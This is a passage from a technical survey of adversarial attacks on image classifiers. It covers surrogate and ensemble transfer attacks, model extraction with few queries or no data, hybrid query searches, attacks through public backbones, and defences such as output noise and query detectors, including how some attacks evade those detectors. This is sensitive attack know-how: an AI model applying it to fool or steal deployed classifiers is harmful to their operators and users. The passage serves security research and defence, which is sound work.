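Attackers can also compute one perturbation on several surrogates together. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that on large models, untargeted examples transferred easily, but targeted ones almost never produced the chosen label on another model. With perturbations computed on an ensemble of models, a large proportion of targeted examples transferred with their labels for the first time. Examples made this way also fooled the commercial image classifier Clarifai. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences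 Competition* (2018), the basic idea is that an example that fools every model in a set is more likely to fool one outside it.

The Euclidean formula suggests how this works. If every model's gradient is the sum of a shared part and an individual part twice as long, and all these parts are at right angles to one another, the cosine between any two models' gradients is 0.20. Averaging the gradients of four surrogates preserves the shared part and halves the length of the individual part, which raises the cosine with the target to 0.32. As more surrogates are added, the cosine approaches a limit of 0.45, because the target's individual part remains unknown. Real gradients are less tidy, but the example shows why extra surrogates bring diminishing returns. To exceed the limit, the attacker needs information about the particular target, for instance from its backbone or its answers to queries.

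Training many models takes a lot of computation, so some attackers take several sets of weights from one model. LGV (large geometric vicinity) trains a finished surrogate for a few more rounds at a high learning rate, saves its weights along the way and attacks the saved versions as an ensemble. Averaging over these versions should reduce the effect of quirks in any single set of weights. Zhang and colleagues caution that this can weaken the attack when the original surrogate is exceptionally good, because the versions near it may be worse.

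*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 attacks on ImageNet photographs at a limit of 4/255, and LGV was among the strongest. Starting from an ordinary surrogate, LGV changed the answers of an undefended network on 87.39% of images, but those of a network hardened by adversarial training on only 2.17%. Collecting more versions of an ordinary model evidently doesn't help much if the target is a different kind of model.

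### Should surrogate and target be equally robust?

Djilani and colleagues then compared an ordinary and a hardened surrogate with the same architecture, adding a second hardened model for the two attacks that needed several surrogates. The ordinary surrogates did better against an undefended ResNet-50, by an average of 35 percentage points, while the hardened surrogates did better against hardened targets, by an average of about 6 points. Across 1,000 images, the gradients of hardened targets were also closer to those of hardened surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures differed.

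The advantage against hardened targets was large only in relative terms. The best attack's success rate on one of the strongest targets rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, so nearly nine out of ten attempts still failed.

The benchmark also included a defence that combines a hardened network with an ordinary one. It ranked second among the tested defences against strong white-box attacks, but several transfer attacks succeeded more often against it than against much simpler defences. Djilani and colleagues suggest that attacks from ordinary surrogates exploited the ordinary network.

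In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) reached a different conclusion about undefended targets. They adversarially trained 36 architectures, then used four small ones as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet photographs altered by up to 16/255, so lower figures mean better transfer.

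| Surrogate | Hardened target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Here the hardened surrogates did better against both kinds of target. Awad and colleagues conclude that hardening one model can put others at risk, because an attacker can use the hardened model to create attacks on them. They propose that hardened networks rely on features many models share. In their illustration, one hardened network attends to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while its unhardened counterpart attends to feather texture and background. A handful of pictures can't establish that explanation. The accuracies also need careful reading, because the hardened targets classify only about 59 to 69% of unaltered photographs correctly and so start from a lower level than the figures suggest.

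The two studies used surrogates hardened to different degrees. Awad and colleagues trained theirs against changes of only 2/255, while those in the 2024 benchmark were deliberately chosen from some of the most robust models available. According to Zhang and colleagues' explanation, mild hardening makes a surrogate smoother with little loss of similarity to ordinary targets, but strong hardening makes it too different from them.

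The perturbation budget probably also matters. In the ImageNette experiments, adversarial training of the surrogate raised the attack success rate against VGG-16 from 11.2% to 14.7% at a budget of 4/255, but from 61.7% to 96.5% at 16/255. A large budget lets the attacker move further from the original image, where a smooth surrogate is most useful. Awad and colleagues attacked at 16/255, while the benchmark mainly used 4/255, so each study used the budget that favours its conclusion.

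An attacker who knows that the target is strongly hardened should therefore use a hardened surrogate, and one who knows that it is undefended should avoid a strongly hardened one. This makes the target's training method useful gray-box knowledge. Without it, a mildly hardened or SAM-trained surrogate seems safer, although none of these experiments tested that directly.

### One image and one attempt

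All the success rates so far are averages over many images. Katzir and Elovici object that averages are of little use to an attacker who can't risk failing. Their example is a person trying to get past an airport's face recognition system, for whom even an 80% chance of success leaves too high a risk of arrest.

Katzir and Elovici tested how well an attacker could predict whether a particular adversarial example would fool the target. The attacker knew the target's architecture, training algorithm and training set, but not its weights. This is a gray-box setting, though they call it black-box. They trained a surrogate and 100 targets that differed only in their random starting weights. They then made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 MNIST digits and tried all 100,000 on every target. On average, an example fooled 8% of the targets. On CIFAR-10, with 10,000 examples made from 100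 photographs, the average was 36%. Very few examples fooled all the targets.

For CIFAR-10, Katzir and Elovici also trained a second surrogate that differed from the first only in its starting weights, and used it to make a matching set of examples with the same attack settings. The two sets gave the same result in 80% of cases, mostly because both failed. When they excluded examples that fooled no target, agreement fell to 27%, and to 14% for targeted transfer. An attacker who repeats the attack with a new surrogate can therefore expect different examples to work.

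Individual results can be hard to predict even when average transfer is high. When Katzir and Elovici tried the digit examples on random forests, which combine many decision trees, average transfer rose to 74%, but results varied more from one example to the next. An example's success on neural networks correlated only weakly (0.24) with its success on the forests. An attacker who doesn't know the target's model type can learn little from trials on the wrong type.

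Katzir and Elovici's averages probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve. The attack they used looks for points just across the surrogate's decision boundary, where a slight difference in the target's boundary is enough to undo the effect. As Demontis and colleagues point out, attacks transfer better if they use the whole perturbation budget to make the surrogate as confident as possible in the wrong answer. The PGD attacks of Zhang and colleagues succeeded on 71.4% of CIFAR-10 images against a network with a different architecture from the surrogate's. That is about twice the average rate between Katzir and Elovici's near-identical networks, though the budgets may have differed.

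Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer is not much of a threat to real systems. That goes too far, since a spammer can send thousands of messages and doesn't mind if most of them fail. It is also possible to improve the odds for a single attempt. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, a paper that Elovici co-wrote, accept that certainty is impossible but show that an attacker can rank examples by how likely they are to transfer. The attacker computes the examples on one surrogate and tries them on a collection $F_0$ of others, chosen to resemble what the target might be. The score of an example $x'$ with correct label $y$ is the share of these models that it fools:

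$$S(x') = \frac{1}{|F_0|} \sum_{f \in F_0} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x') \neq y\big]$$

The attacker then uses only the examples with the highest scores. According to Levy and colleagues, this raised the success rate from about 20% for randomly chosen examples to nearly the rate that the best possible selection would achieve, and to 100% in some settings. The attacker runs all the trials on their own models, so the target's operator sees nothing until the real attempt.

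The method works best for attackers who can choose among many inputs, such as a malware author with several programs to hide. Someone who has to get their own face past a camera can only choose among perturbations of one image. In Katzir and Elovici's experiments, success varied much less between perturbations of the same image than between images. For the digits, the standard deviation was 0.02 within an image and 0.18 overall. For CIFAR-10, it was 0.19 within an image and 0.45 overall. If an image is a poor starting point, ranking its perturbations may not help much.

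## Distilling a surrogate with few queries or no data

The 2016 attack needed example inputs and, on ImageNet, would have taken about 640,000 queries. An attacker who can't collect examples or can't make that many queries can send the target unrelated photographs or train a generator to produce inputs. A third approach fits the surrogate only to the target's behavior on inputs close to the one image the attacker wants to alter.

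### Photographs of other things

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, copied image classifiers by sending them random photographs from a different collection and training a surrogate on the resulting predictions. The attacker doesn't know the target's architecture, its training data, or even what its categories mean. The paper reports that a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service could cost as little as $30.

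However, *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which re-examines this attack, notes that it assumes the service returns a probability for every category. The surrogate also starts as a public pre-trained network, so it can already recognise a great deal before the first query.

In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) measured how much the query images can differ from the target's data. They tried to copy two classifiers, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on SVHN, a set of house-number photos.

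| Target and its accuracy | Images sent to the target | Surrogate's accuracy on the target's task |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 95.5% | CIFAR-100, drawn from the same larger collection | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 95.5% | SVHN | 66.6% at best |
| CIFAR-10, 95.5% | MNIST | 37.2% at best |
| SVHN, 96.2% | Random noise | over 84% |

Digit recognition is evidently simple enough to learn from noise, but the harder task required images close to the real ones. Truong and colleagues suspect that collecting good enough images for a complex target could cost nearly as much as training a model from scratch.

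### A generator that looks for disagreement

An attacker without suitable images can train a generator $G$, a network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The generator and the surrogate $s$ play a game against each other, with the target $f$ as referee:

$$\min_{s}\,\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(G(z)),\,s(G(z))\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the two models' outputs differ. The attacker alternates between adjusting the generator to increase this difference and adjusting the surrogate to reduce it. The generator therefore keeps producing queries on which the surrogate still differs from the target.

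Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DaST*, point out that an unconstrained generator may produce only a few kinds of image. They gave the generator a separate branch for each category and penalised a branch when its images were not classified as that category. Ideally the target would classify the images, but the penalty would then require the target's gradient, so they used the surrogate instead.

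The main game has the same difficulty. Adjusting the surrogate is straightforward, because its weights have no effect on the target's answers. To adjust the generator, the attacker has to know how the disagreement changes as the image changes, and this depends on the target's gradient. Truong and colleagues estimate it by querying the target with slightly altered images:

$$\hat{\nabla}\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} n\,\frac{\mathcal{L}(x+\eta u_i)-\mathcal{L}(x)}{\eta}\,u_i$$

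The image $x$ has $n$ values, each $u_i$ is a random direction, and $\eta$ is a small step of 0.001. The attacker only needs to estimate the gradient with respect to the image, because they own the generator and can calculate exactly how its millions of weights affect the image.

With a single random direction ($m=1$), the gradient estimate is very poor. It points along that direction or directly against it, whichever increases the disagreement, and is nearly at right angles to the true gradient. It was still good enough to train the surrogate to 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 10 million queries. With ten directions, this took about 20 million, because the better estimates used queries that could have trained the surrogate. When Truong and colleagues randomly reversed the estimate half the time, accuracy never rose above 20%.

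They also found a way to get more out of the probabilities. A classifier first computes a raw score $v_i$ for each category, called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities $p_i$. The conversion adds the same unknown constant to every logarithm:

$$\log p_i = v_i - C(x)$$

In the three networks checked, the logits averaged almost exactly zero. Subtracting the mean of the $\log p_i$ therefore removes $C(x)$ and recovers the logits with an error of about 0.00002 or less. A CIFAR-10 surrogate trained on the recovered logits reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for one trained on the uncorrected $\log p_i$.

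That result took 20 million queries, or 400 for every image in the CIFAR-10 training set. The SVHN surrogate reached 95.2% with 2 million. Neither query count includes the trial runs needed to find good settings. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) contrasts these counts with the thousands of queries that Knockoff Nets needs.

Truong and colleagues measured how well their surrogates classify, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured whether attacks on the surrogates transfer. The table gives Zhou and colleagues' success rates for an untargeted iterative attack similar to PGD, on images that the target had classified correctly.

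| Surrogate | MNIST: accuracy | MNIST: attack success | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the target's own training set | not given | 85.70% | not given | 59.18% |
| Generated images, target returns probabilities | 97.82% | 96.36% | 25.15% | 59.71% |
| Generated images, target returns labels | 83.95% | 64.61% | 20.35% | 28.42% |

The CIFAR-10 surrogate classified only a quarter of the photographs correctly, yet its attacks transferred as well as those from a surrogate trained on real data. However, the attacks' success depended heavily on the surrogate's architecture. The surrogate in the table was a ResNet-50, and the target was a VGG-16. Using a VGG-13 surrogate, from the target's family, raised the success rate to 93.13%, while using a ResNet-18 lowered it to 31.70%. So even an attacker with no data benefits from knowing roughly what kind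 of network the target is.

Zhou and colleagues also attacked a digit classifier hosted on Microsoft Azure, the example model from a tutorial. They trained a surrogate using 20 million queries that returned only labels, and the classifier misread 98.35% of the resulting adversarial examples. An attack that searched for each adversarial example without a surrogate succeeded every time, with about 671 queries per image. The surrogate therefore saves queries only if the attacker wants to alter more than about 30,000 images. The 2016 attack on MetaMind's model had used 100 hand-drawn digits and about 6,400 queries. Doing without those digits seems to have required thousands of times as many queries, although the services, perturbations and success rates also differed.

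Later attacks reduced these requirements. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) describes methods that change the generator's objective so that it no longer needs the target's gradient, and another method that needs only labels. According to the paper, this last method is not strictly data-free because it starts from a synthetic set of random shapes on coloured backgrounds.

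More recent attackers use ready-made image generators. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), the attacker generates images from text prompts with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and sends each to the target once for its label. *DiMEx* (2026) uses a similar pre-trained generator but searches for the most informative images it can produce. These attackers have no images of their own, but the generator was trained on a vast number of other people's. Such generators will probably help least with rare or private kinds of data, which were the original reason for data-free extraction.

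### Combining a surrogate with a query search

Many black-box attacks use no surrogate. They send the target slightly altered copies of an image, estimate the target's gradient from the changes in its scores, use the estimate to adjust the image, and repeat. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) combines this search with surrogates, using each to improve the other. The attacker, who already has several surrogates for the target's task, first computes an adversarial example on them and tries it on the target. If it fails, the search starts from the failed example instead of the original image. The attacker then uses the target's answers from the search as extra training data for the surrogates.

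The table gives the average number of queries per adversarial example for two search methods, AutoZOOM and NES. The attacker tried to make the target predict its least likely label, with a perturbation limit of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 (about 13/255) on the other two datasets.

| Target | Search method | From the original image | From the surrogates' example | With retrained surrogates as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
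| MNIST | AutoZOOM | 1,610 | 282 | 194 |
| MNIST | NES | 3,284 | 1,000 | 671 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoZOOM | 1,203 | 276 | 459 |
| CIFAR-10 | NES | 1,091 | 340 | 427 |
| ImageNet | AutoZOOM | 44,354 | 30,089 | not tested |
| ImageNet | NES | 18,797 | 14,430 | not tested |

Starting from the surrogates' adversarial example helped on every undefended target. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, more than 60% of these examples transferred immediately and so needed only one query. Those that failed to transfer were still useful starting points, and on MNIST they reduced AutoZOOM's average from 3,248 queries to 770. On ImageNet only 3.4% transferred directly, so most of the reduction in queries there came from better starting points.

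Retraining the surrogates helped on MNIST but hurt on CIFAR-10, where the share of examples that transferred fell from 65.6% to 19.7% with AutoZOOM. Suya and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suspect that the images from a search are close variants of the same few photographs and too similar for a surrogate to learn much else from them. They didn't try retraining on ImageNet because of the computation required.

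Against a hardened CIFAR-10 network, ordinary surrogates reduced AutoZOOM's queries by only 3.8%, and hardened surrogates reduced them by 20.5%. The attacker could save far more by choosing which images to attack first. The surrogates' examples fooled this network on 101 of 1,000 images. Fooling it on ten more took 26,336 queries when the attacker tried the remaining images in random order, 3,465 when the attacker started with those on which the surrogates were easiest to fool, and 1,248 when the attacker sorted them by the scores the target had already returned for the failed examples.

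### A surrogate for one image

Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, also retrain a surrogate on the target's answers to failed attacks, but they ask much less of it. Suya and colleagues judged their retrained surrogates on new images. In Contract And Conquer (CAC), the surrogate only has to resemble the target near a single image $x$ with the correct label $y$:

1. The attacker takes 10,000 random images from a collection of similar data, keeps the 299 closest to $x$ and asks the target to label them. With $x$ itself, this gives 300 training points.
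2. The attacker trains a small surrogate, a ResNet-18, on these points.
3. The attacker computes an adversarial example $z_j$ on the surrogate, where $j$ is the number of the round. The method takes three gradient steps and resembles PGD, except that each step keeps some of the momentum of the previous one. At first it may go anywhere within a distance $\delta$ of $x$.
4. The attacker sends $z_j$ to the target and stops if the target gives the same wrong label as the surrogate.
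5. Otherwise the attacker adds $z_j$ and the target's answer to the training points, shrinks the search region and returns to step 2.

The new region consists of all points within $\delta$ of $x$ that are also within $\rho_j$ of the failed example, where

$$\rho_j = t\,\|z_j - z_{j-1}\|_\infty, \qquad z_0 = x$$

The double bars denote the largest change to any pixel value, and $t$ was 0.99. Each move from one example to the next can therefore be at most 99% as long as the one before, and the region shrinks around the latest failed example rather than the original image. In practice, the attacker computes ten examples per round from different random starting points. If the attack succeeds with queries left, the attacker starts again with a smaller $\delta$ to look for a less visible change.

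#### The guarantee

Chistyakova and Pautov prove that CAC will fool the target within a fixed number of rounds if three assumptions hold:

- In every round, the attacker finds a point in the current search region that the surrogate mislabels.
- The surrogate gives every training point the same label as the target, and by a clear margin: half the gap between its highest and second-highest scores is larger than a constant $c$.
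- The surrogate's scores change at a limited rate. If no pixel value moves by more than $r$, no score moves by more than $\gamma r$, with the same $\gamma$ in every round.

The attack then succeeds at the latest in the first round $k$ for which

$$\delta\,t^{k} \le \frac{c}{\gamma}$$

The proof works because the moves keep getting shorter. Eventually the new example $z_j$ is so close to the previous one, $z_{j-1}$, that every surrogate score changes by less than $c$ between them. The surrogate's top two scores at $z_{j-1}$ are more than $2c$ apart, so it must give both points the same label. If $z_{j-1}$ had not fooled the target, the target would have labelled it $y$, the surrogate would have learned that label, and it would label $z_j$ as $y$ too. But the first assumption requires the surrogate to mislabel $z_j$, so $z_{j-1}$ must have fooled the target.

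The guarantee depends mainly on the first assumption, that the attacker can keep finding images near $x$ that the surrogate mislabels. If the target correctly labels every image within $\delta$ of $x$, the surrogate learns the label $y$ at one point after another until the attacker can't find any such images, and the guarantee no longer holds. An attacker can check the assumption each round but can't know in advance that it will keep holding. Chistyakova and Pautov think a suitable surrogate can satisfy it, and they list weakening it as future work.

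They intend the method partly for regulators and auditors who need to prove that a model is not robust. Any adversarial example proves that, however the auditor found it. A guarantee could add a limit on the number of queries, but the paper doesn't give the values of $c$ and $\gamma$ needed to calculate it. If $c$ were 0.1 and $\gamma$ were 100, then with the paper's $\delta$ of 0.125 and $t$ of 0.99, the guarantee would take effect after 481 rounds. The usual budget was 500 queries, of which the starting set takes about 300. Setting $t$ to 0.9 would reduce the limit to 46 rounds, but the search region would shrink so quickly that the first assumption would be more likely to fail.

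#### The measurements

Chistyakova and Pautov tested CAC on 100 correctly classified images per target. The table shows the ImageNet results when the target returned only labels. ViT-B is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The distance is the largest change to any pixel value, averaged over the images.

| Attack | ResNet-50: success | ResNet-50: distance | ViT-B: success | ViT-B: distance | Average queries |
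|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | 100% | 0.153 | 100% | 0.165 | 488–489 |
| GeoDA | 100% | 0.180 | 100% | 0.190 | 525–540 |
| HopSkipJump, per-pixel version | 100% | 0.361 | 100% | 0.563 | 500 |
| Sign-OPT | 100% | 0.551 | 100% | 0.708 | 548–557 |
| PAR, for transformers | – | – | 100% | 0.889 | 322 |
| AdvViT, for transformers | – | – | 75% | 0.584 | 461 |

The success rates are not very informative here, because label-only attacks of this kind typically begin with an image that the target already misclassifies and move it towards the original. They differ in how close they get. CAC got closest by this measure, but its lead over GeoDA was modest. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B, the two were nearly equal (0.070 and 0.071). By Euclidean distance, PAR and AdvViT did better than CAC on the ImageNet transformer. The query counts are not very informative either, because CAC uses its remaining queries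 to improve on its first success.

The advantage was clearer when the target returned probabilities. CAC succeeded on all images for both ImageNet targets. Square Attack, which tries random changes within a fixed limit, succeeded on 98% for the ResNet-50 but only 26% for ViT-B. SparseRS, which makes large changes to a limited number of pixels, succeeded on 94% and 79%, respectively.

The reported distances appear to exceed the attacks' limits. CAC may not change any pixel value by more than 0.125, yet its average distance on ImageNet is as high as 0.165. Chistyakova and Pautov limit Square Attack to 32/255, also about 0.125, but report its distance as exactly 0.250. They may have scaled pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which would double every distance and explain both discrepancies, but they don't mention doing so. If they did, CAC changed the ResNet-50 images by about 20/255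 on average. Otherwise, it changed them by about 39/255. Both are well above the common budget of 8/255.

CAC also has to start again for every image, with 500 new queries and repeated rounds of training. A general surrogate for ImageNet would need about as many queries as 1,280 CAC attacks under the doubling rule of the 2016 attack. An attacker with fewer images to attack would save queries with CAC, provided they have similar images to start from. Chistyakova and Pautov did not compare CAC with other surrogate-based attacks or with the hybrid attack, and did not test it on hardened targets.

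### Scores, labels and noise

Some of these attacks depend much more than others on what the target returns. According to *ADS-C* (2026), researchers attribute the advantage of distilling from probabilities rather than labels to the fact that probabilities reveal how categories relate. If a target gives a photograph 70% for "wolf", 25% for "husky" and almost nothing for "teapot", the surrogate learns something about all three categories, whereas from the label alone it would learn only that "wolf" came first.

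Truong and colleagues' generator needs the full list of scores because recovering the logits requires the mean over all categories, which an attacker who sees only the top five scores can't calculate. The gradient estimate also fails if the target returns only labels. A step of 0.001 hardly ever changes the label, so the measured difference is usually zero. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, hiding the probabilities halved the success rate on CIFAR-10. CAC lost far less with labels alone. It still fooled the target on every image, though its average distances were 9 to 40% larger than with probabilities.

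An operator can also round the scores. If one image gets a probability of 0.9134 and a slightly altered copy gets 0.9138, both become 0.91, and the attacker can't measure the slope between them. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes the same effect on attacks that try to recover a network's exact weights. It concludes that less precise outputs do not generally prevent these attacks, because they have also succeeded with labels alone. They can become impractical in deeper networks, however. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found that some neurons switch on or off so rarely that recovering them from labels takes an exponential number of queries. This protects the exact weights, but an attacker can build a useful surrogate without them.

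Adding noise to the scores increases the number of queries needed for extraction. In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set the amount of noise relative to the typical gap between the target's two highest logits. Across more than thirty combinations of model and data set, they could predict the effect of a given amount of noise with an average error of 0.6 to 1.4%, and the quality of the surrogates generally varied with the amount of noise. But attackers can send the same image repeatedly and average the answers. Averaging $k$ independent answers divides the typical error by $\sqrt{k}$, so reducing it to a tenth takes 100 queries per image. Wang and colleagues describe the defence as a way to make attackers use more queries, not as a way to rule the attack out.

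Adding the same noise to the answer every time an image is submitted would stop an attacker from removing the noise by repeating the query and averaging the answers. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes an attack that gets around this by averaging the answers to several altered versions of the image. The noise also affects honest customers, and *Let Them Steal* (2026) notes that these defences protect better the more they degrade the service, which makes them hard to use where accuracy matters.

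An operator whose service returns only labels can still defend against extraction by deliberately returning some wrong ones. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested several extraction attacks on targets that changed 10% of their answers at random. The paper's own attack, designed to use few queries and only labels, remained the best of those compared. The targets were networks that classify points in a graph, such as the members of a social network, so the result may not hold for image classifiers. The defense would also give honest customers wrong answers about a tenth of the time, which could deter operators from using it.

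### Detecting the queries

An operator can also watch for suspicious queries instead of changing the answers. An attacker searching for one adversarial example sends many nearly identical images. Blacklight, a well-known detector, computes short fingerprints of incoming images and raises an alarm when too many match within a certain period. In tests for *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), it caught one competing label-only attack 95% of the time and the others every time. The paper's own attack evaded Blacklight after the researchers added randomness, which made the fingerprints differ.

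*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) proposes a stricter detector. OARS, an attack that adapts to such defences, still produced adversarial examples, but only by adding a lot of visible noise. The paper argues that any other attack that evades the detector would need similarly large changes. One attack is weak evidence for that, given that Guo and colleagues' image transformations failed once other researchers attacked them directly.

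Attacks that train a general surrogate are harder to spot in this way. Knockoff Nets sends ordinary, largely unrelated photographs. Zhou and colleagues claim that their generated images are also harder to detect because no two queries are the same, although 20 million queries from one customer would attract attention by their number. Truong and colleagues' attack is easier to detect because every gradient estimate needs at least two almost identical images. Another detector, PRADA, uses the distances between a customer's queries, and *DiMEx* lists it as ineffective against natural-looking images.

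CAC falls in between. Its first 300 or so queries are different photographs, and the remaining 200 are variations on a single image, which is the pattern Blacklight is designed to detect. The variations can be fairly far apart, at least in the early rounds, so it's unclear how many of their fingerprints would match. Chistyakova and Pautov did not test their attack against a detector.

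## When the backbone is public and the fine-tuning is secret

Many classifiers consist of a public backbone and a small head that the operator trained on private data. An attacker can download the backbone, which contains most of the weights, instead of reconstructing it. How much the secret part protects the target depends largely on whether the operator also retrained the backbone.

### Inherited weaknesses

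Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) showed in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* that image classifiers built on a public model inherit its weaknesses. They call the public model the teacher and the new one the student. The student starts as a copy of the teacher with a new last layer for its own categories. The operator then freezes the first $K$ layers and trains the rest.

The attacker picks an image $x_t$ from the category that the student should wrongly report, and searches for an altered version $x'$ of another image $x$:

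$$\min_{x'}\ \|T_K(x') - T_K(x_t)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x', x) < P$$

Here $T_K$ is the output of the teacher's layer $K$, $d$ estimates how distorted the image looks to a person, and $P$ is the perturbation budget. Each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so if both images produced exactly the same output at layer $K$, the student would give them the same label, whatever its later layers had learned. A perfect match is rarely possible within the budget, but a close one is often enough. The attacker needs none of the student's training data and sends the student only one query, the finished image.

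The table gives success rates on images that the students had classified correctly, with 1,000 attempts per figure.

| Student's task | Frozen layers | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | none of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The attack does worse the more layers the operator retrains. The comparison isn't controlled, because the student models also differ in task, teacher and perturbation budget, and Wang and colleagues used whichever training method was most accurate for each task. The untargeted result on iris recognition is also weak evidence, since that classifier failed nearly every time even when they matched the wrong layer.

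The attack depends on targeting the features. When Wang and colleagues attacked the teacher through its last layer, as in an ordinary white-box attack, fewer than 0.3% of the resulting images fooled the students. A student has a different last layer and therefore different decision boundaries.

Retraining every layer doesn't protect a model if the weights hardly change. Following a PyTorch tutorial, Wang and colleagues built a classifier that tells ants from bees. The attack succeeded on 88.0% of attempts when they had frozen the backbone and on 87.4% when they had retrained every layer. They attribute the similar rates to the short training, which was 25 passes through the data at a very low learning rate. The task also favours the attacker, because with two categories any mistake produces the label the attacker wanted.

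Other researchers soon developed attacks that needed no target image. *Headless Horseman* (2020) describes an attack that uses only the feature extractor and needs no labels. It lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by over 40%. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* likewise assumes an attacker who has only the public pre-trained model.

### A notation for what the attacker knows

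Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, set out to measure what each further piece of knowledge is worth. In slightly simplified form, they describe a model as

$$\mathcal{M} = \big(\mathcal{D},\ \mathcal{W},\ \mathcal{B},\ \mathcal{F}\big), \qquad \mathcal{F} = (\mathcal{T}, \mathcal{Z})$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the data set used for fine-tuning, $\mathcal{W}$ the final weights, and $\mathcal{B}$ the backbone with its public weights. The last part, $\mathcal{F}$, is the fine-tuning recipe. It consists of the mode $\mathcal{T}$ (head only or all weights) and the depth $\mathcal{Z}$, the number of layers in the new head.

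What the attacker knows is the "unit of release" $\mathcal{R}$, which has the same form but an asterisk for every unknown. An attacker who knows the backbone and the mode, but not the data set, the depth or the final weights, has

$$\mathcal{R} = \big(*,\ *,\ \mathcal{B},\ (\mathcal{T}, *)\big)$$

A white-box attacker has no asterisks, a black-box attacker has only asterisks, and every gray-box attacker in the study knows at least the backbone. The notation doesn't show how close a wrong guess is. If the operator used CIFAR-10, an attacker who guesses CIFAR-100 gets the same asterisk as one who guesses pictures of flowers. The notation also omits preprocessing.

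Arakelyan and colleagues started from 21 public backbones with five architectures. All were trained by self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled images by solving an artificial task, such as restoring the colours of a greyscale image. They fine-tuned each backbone on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Oxford-IIIT Pets and Oxford Flowers-102, in both modes, with heads of one or three layers.

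That makes 16 models per backbone and 336 altogether. The paper gives a total of 352, and the other 16 may be a second set that the researchers trained for a separate test of the weights. Each model served as a target for surrogates made from the same backbone, which gives 240 pairs per backbone, or about 5,000 in all. The paper's figure of roughly 20,000 comparisons presumably counts each pair under several attacks.

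### Attacking the features alone

The surrogates in this study have heads and attack through them. Arakelyan and colleagues also tried a simpler method, the backbone attack, which uses neither a head nor labels. It is PGD with a different loss:

$$\tilde{x}_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\tilde{x}_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\tilde{x}_t}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{B}}(x, \tilde{x}_t)\big)\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{B}}(x, \tilde{x}) = 1 - \cos\big(\mathcal{B}(x), \mathcal{B}(\tilde{x})\big)$$

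The attacker runs the original image $x$ through the backbone once and keeps the resulting feature vector as a fixed reference. Each step then changes the altered image $\tilde{x}$ to turn its feature vector further away from that reference. The loss is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

The attack has to start from a random point within the budget, although the published algorithm makes this optional. At the original image, the cosine similarity is already at its maximum of 1, so the gradient is zero and, rounding errors aside, PGD would never move.

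Pushing the features away doesn't guarantee a wrong label. Suppose an image has three features, $(3, 1, 0)$, and the target's head compares the first (evidence for "cat") with the second (evidence for "dog") and ignores the third. Changing the features to $(1, 3, 0)$ gives a loss of 0.40 and changes the label from "cat" to "dog". Changing them to $(3, 1, 4)$ gives a similar loss, 0.38, but the label stays "cat". An attacker without the head can't tell which change will alter the label, and so relies on the head using most of the features.

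Arakelyan and colleagues report that the backbone attack transferred better than almost all the surrogate attacks and came close to white-box success, whatever the target's fine-tuning mode, data set or depth. A surrogate's head can hinder an attack, and the 2018 experiments suggest this is because the attack concentrates on the features that head uses, while the target's head may rely on others. The backbone attack did less well against detectors of AI-generated images, which the next section covers.

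A backbone's features also serve tasks other than classification. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, disrupt these features as much as possible and measure the damage to several tasks that share the backbone. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, target the internal structure of transformers. Their attack affected classification, captioning, image search, segmentation and depth estimation. An attacker can therefore prepare images against a popular backbone before knowing what its users have built with it.

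### Which gaps cost the attacker most

For the surrogate attacks, Arakelyan and colleagues compared each transfer rate with the success rate of a white-box attack on the same target. Getting the fine-tuning mode wrong hurt the attack most, followed by getting the data set wrong and then the depth of the head. The order was the same for targeted and untargeted attacks.

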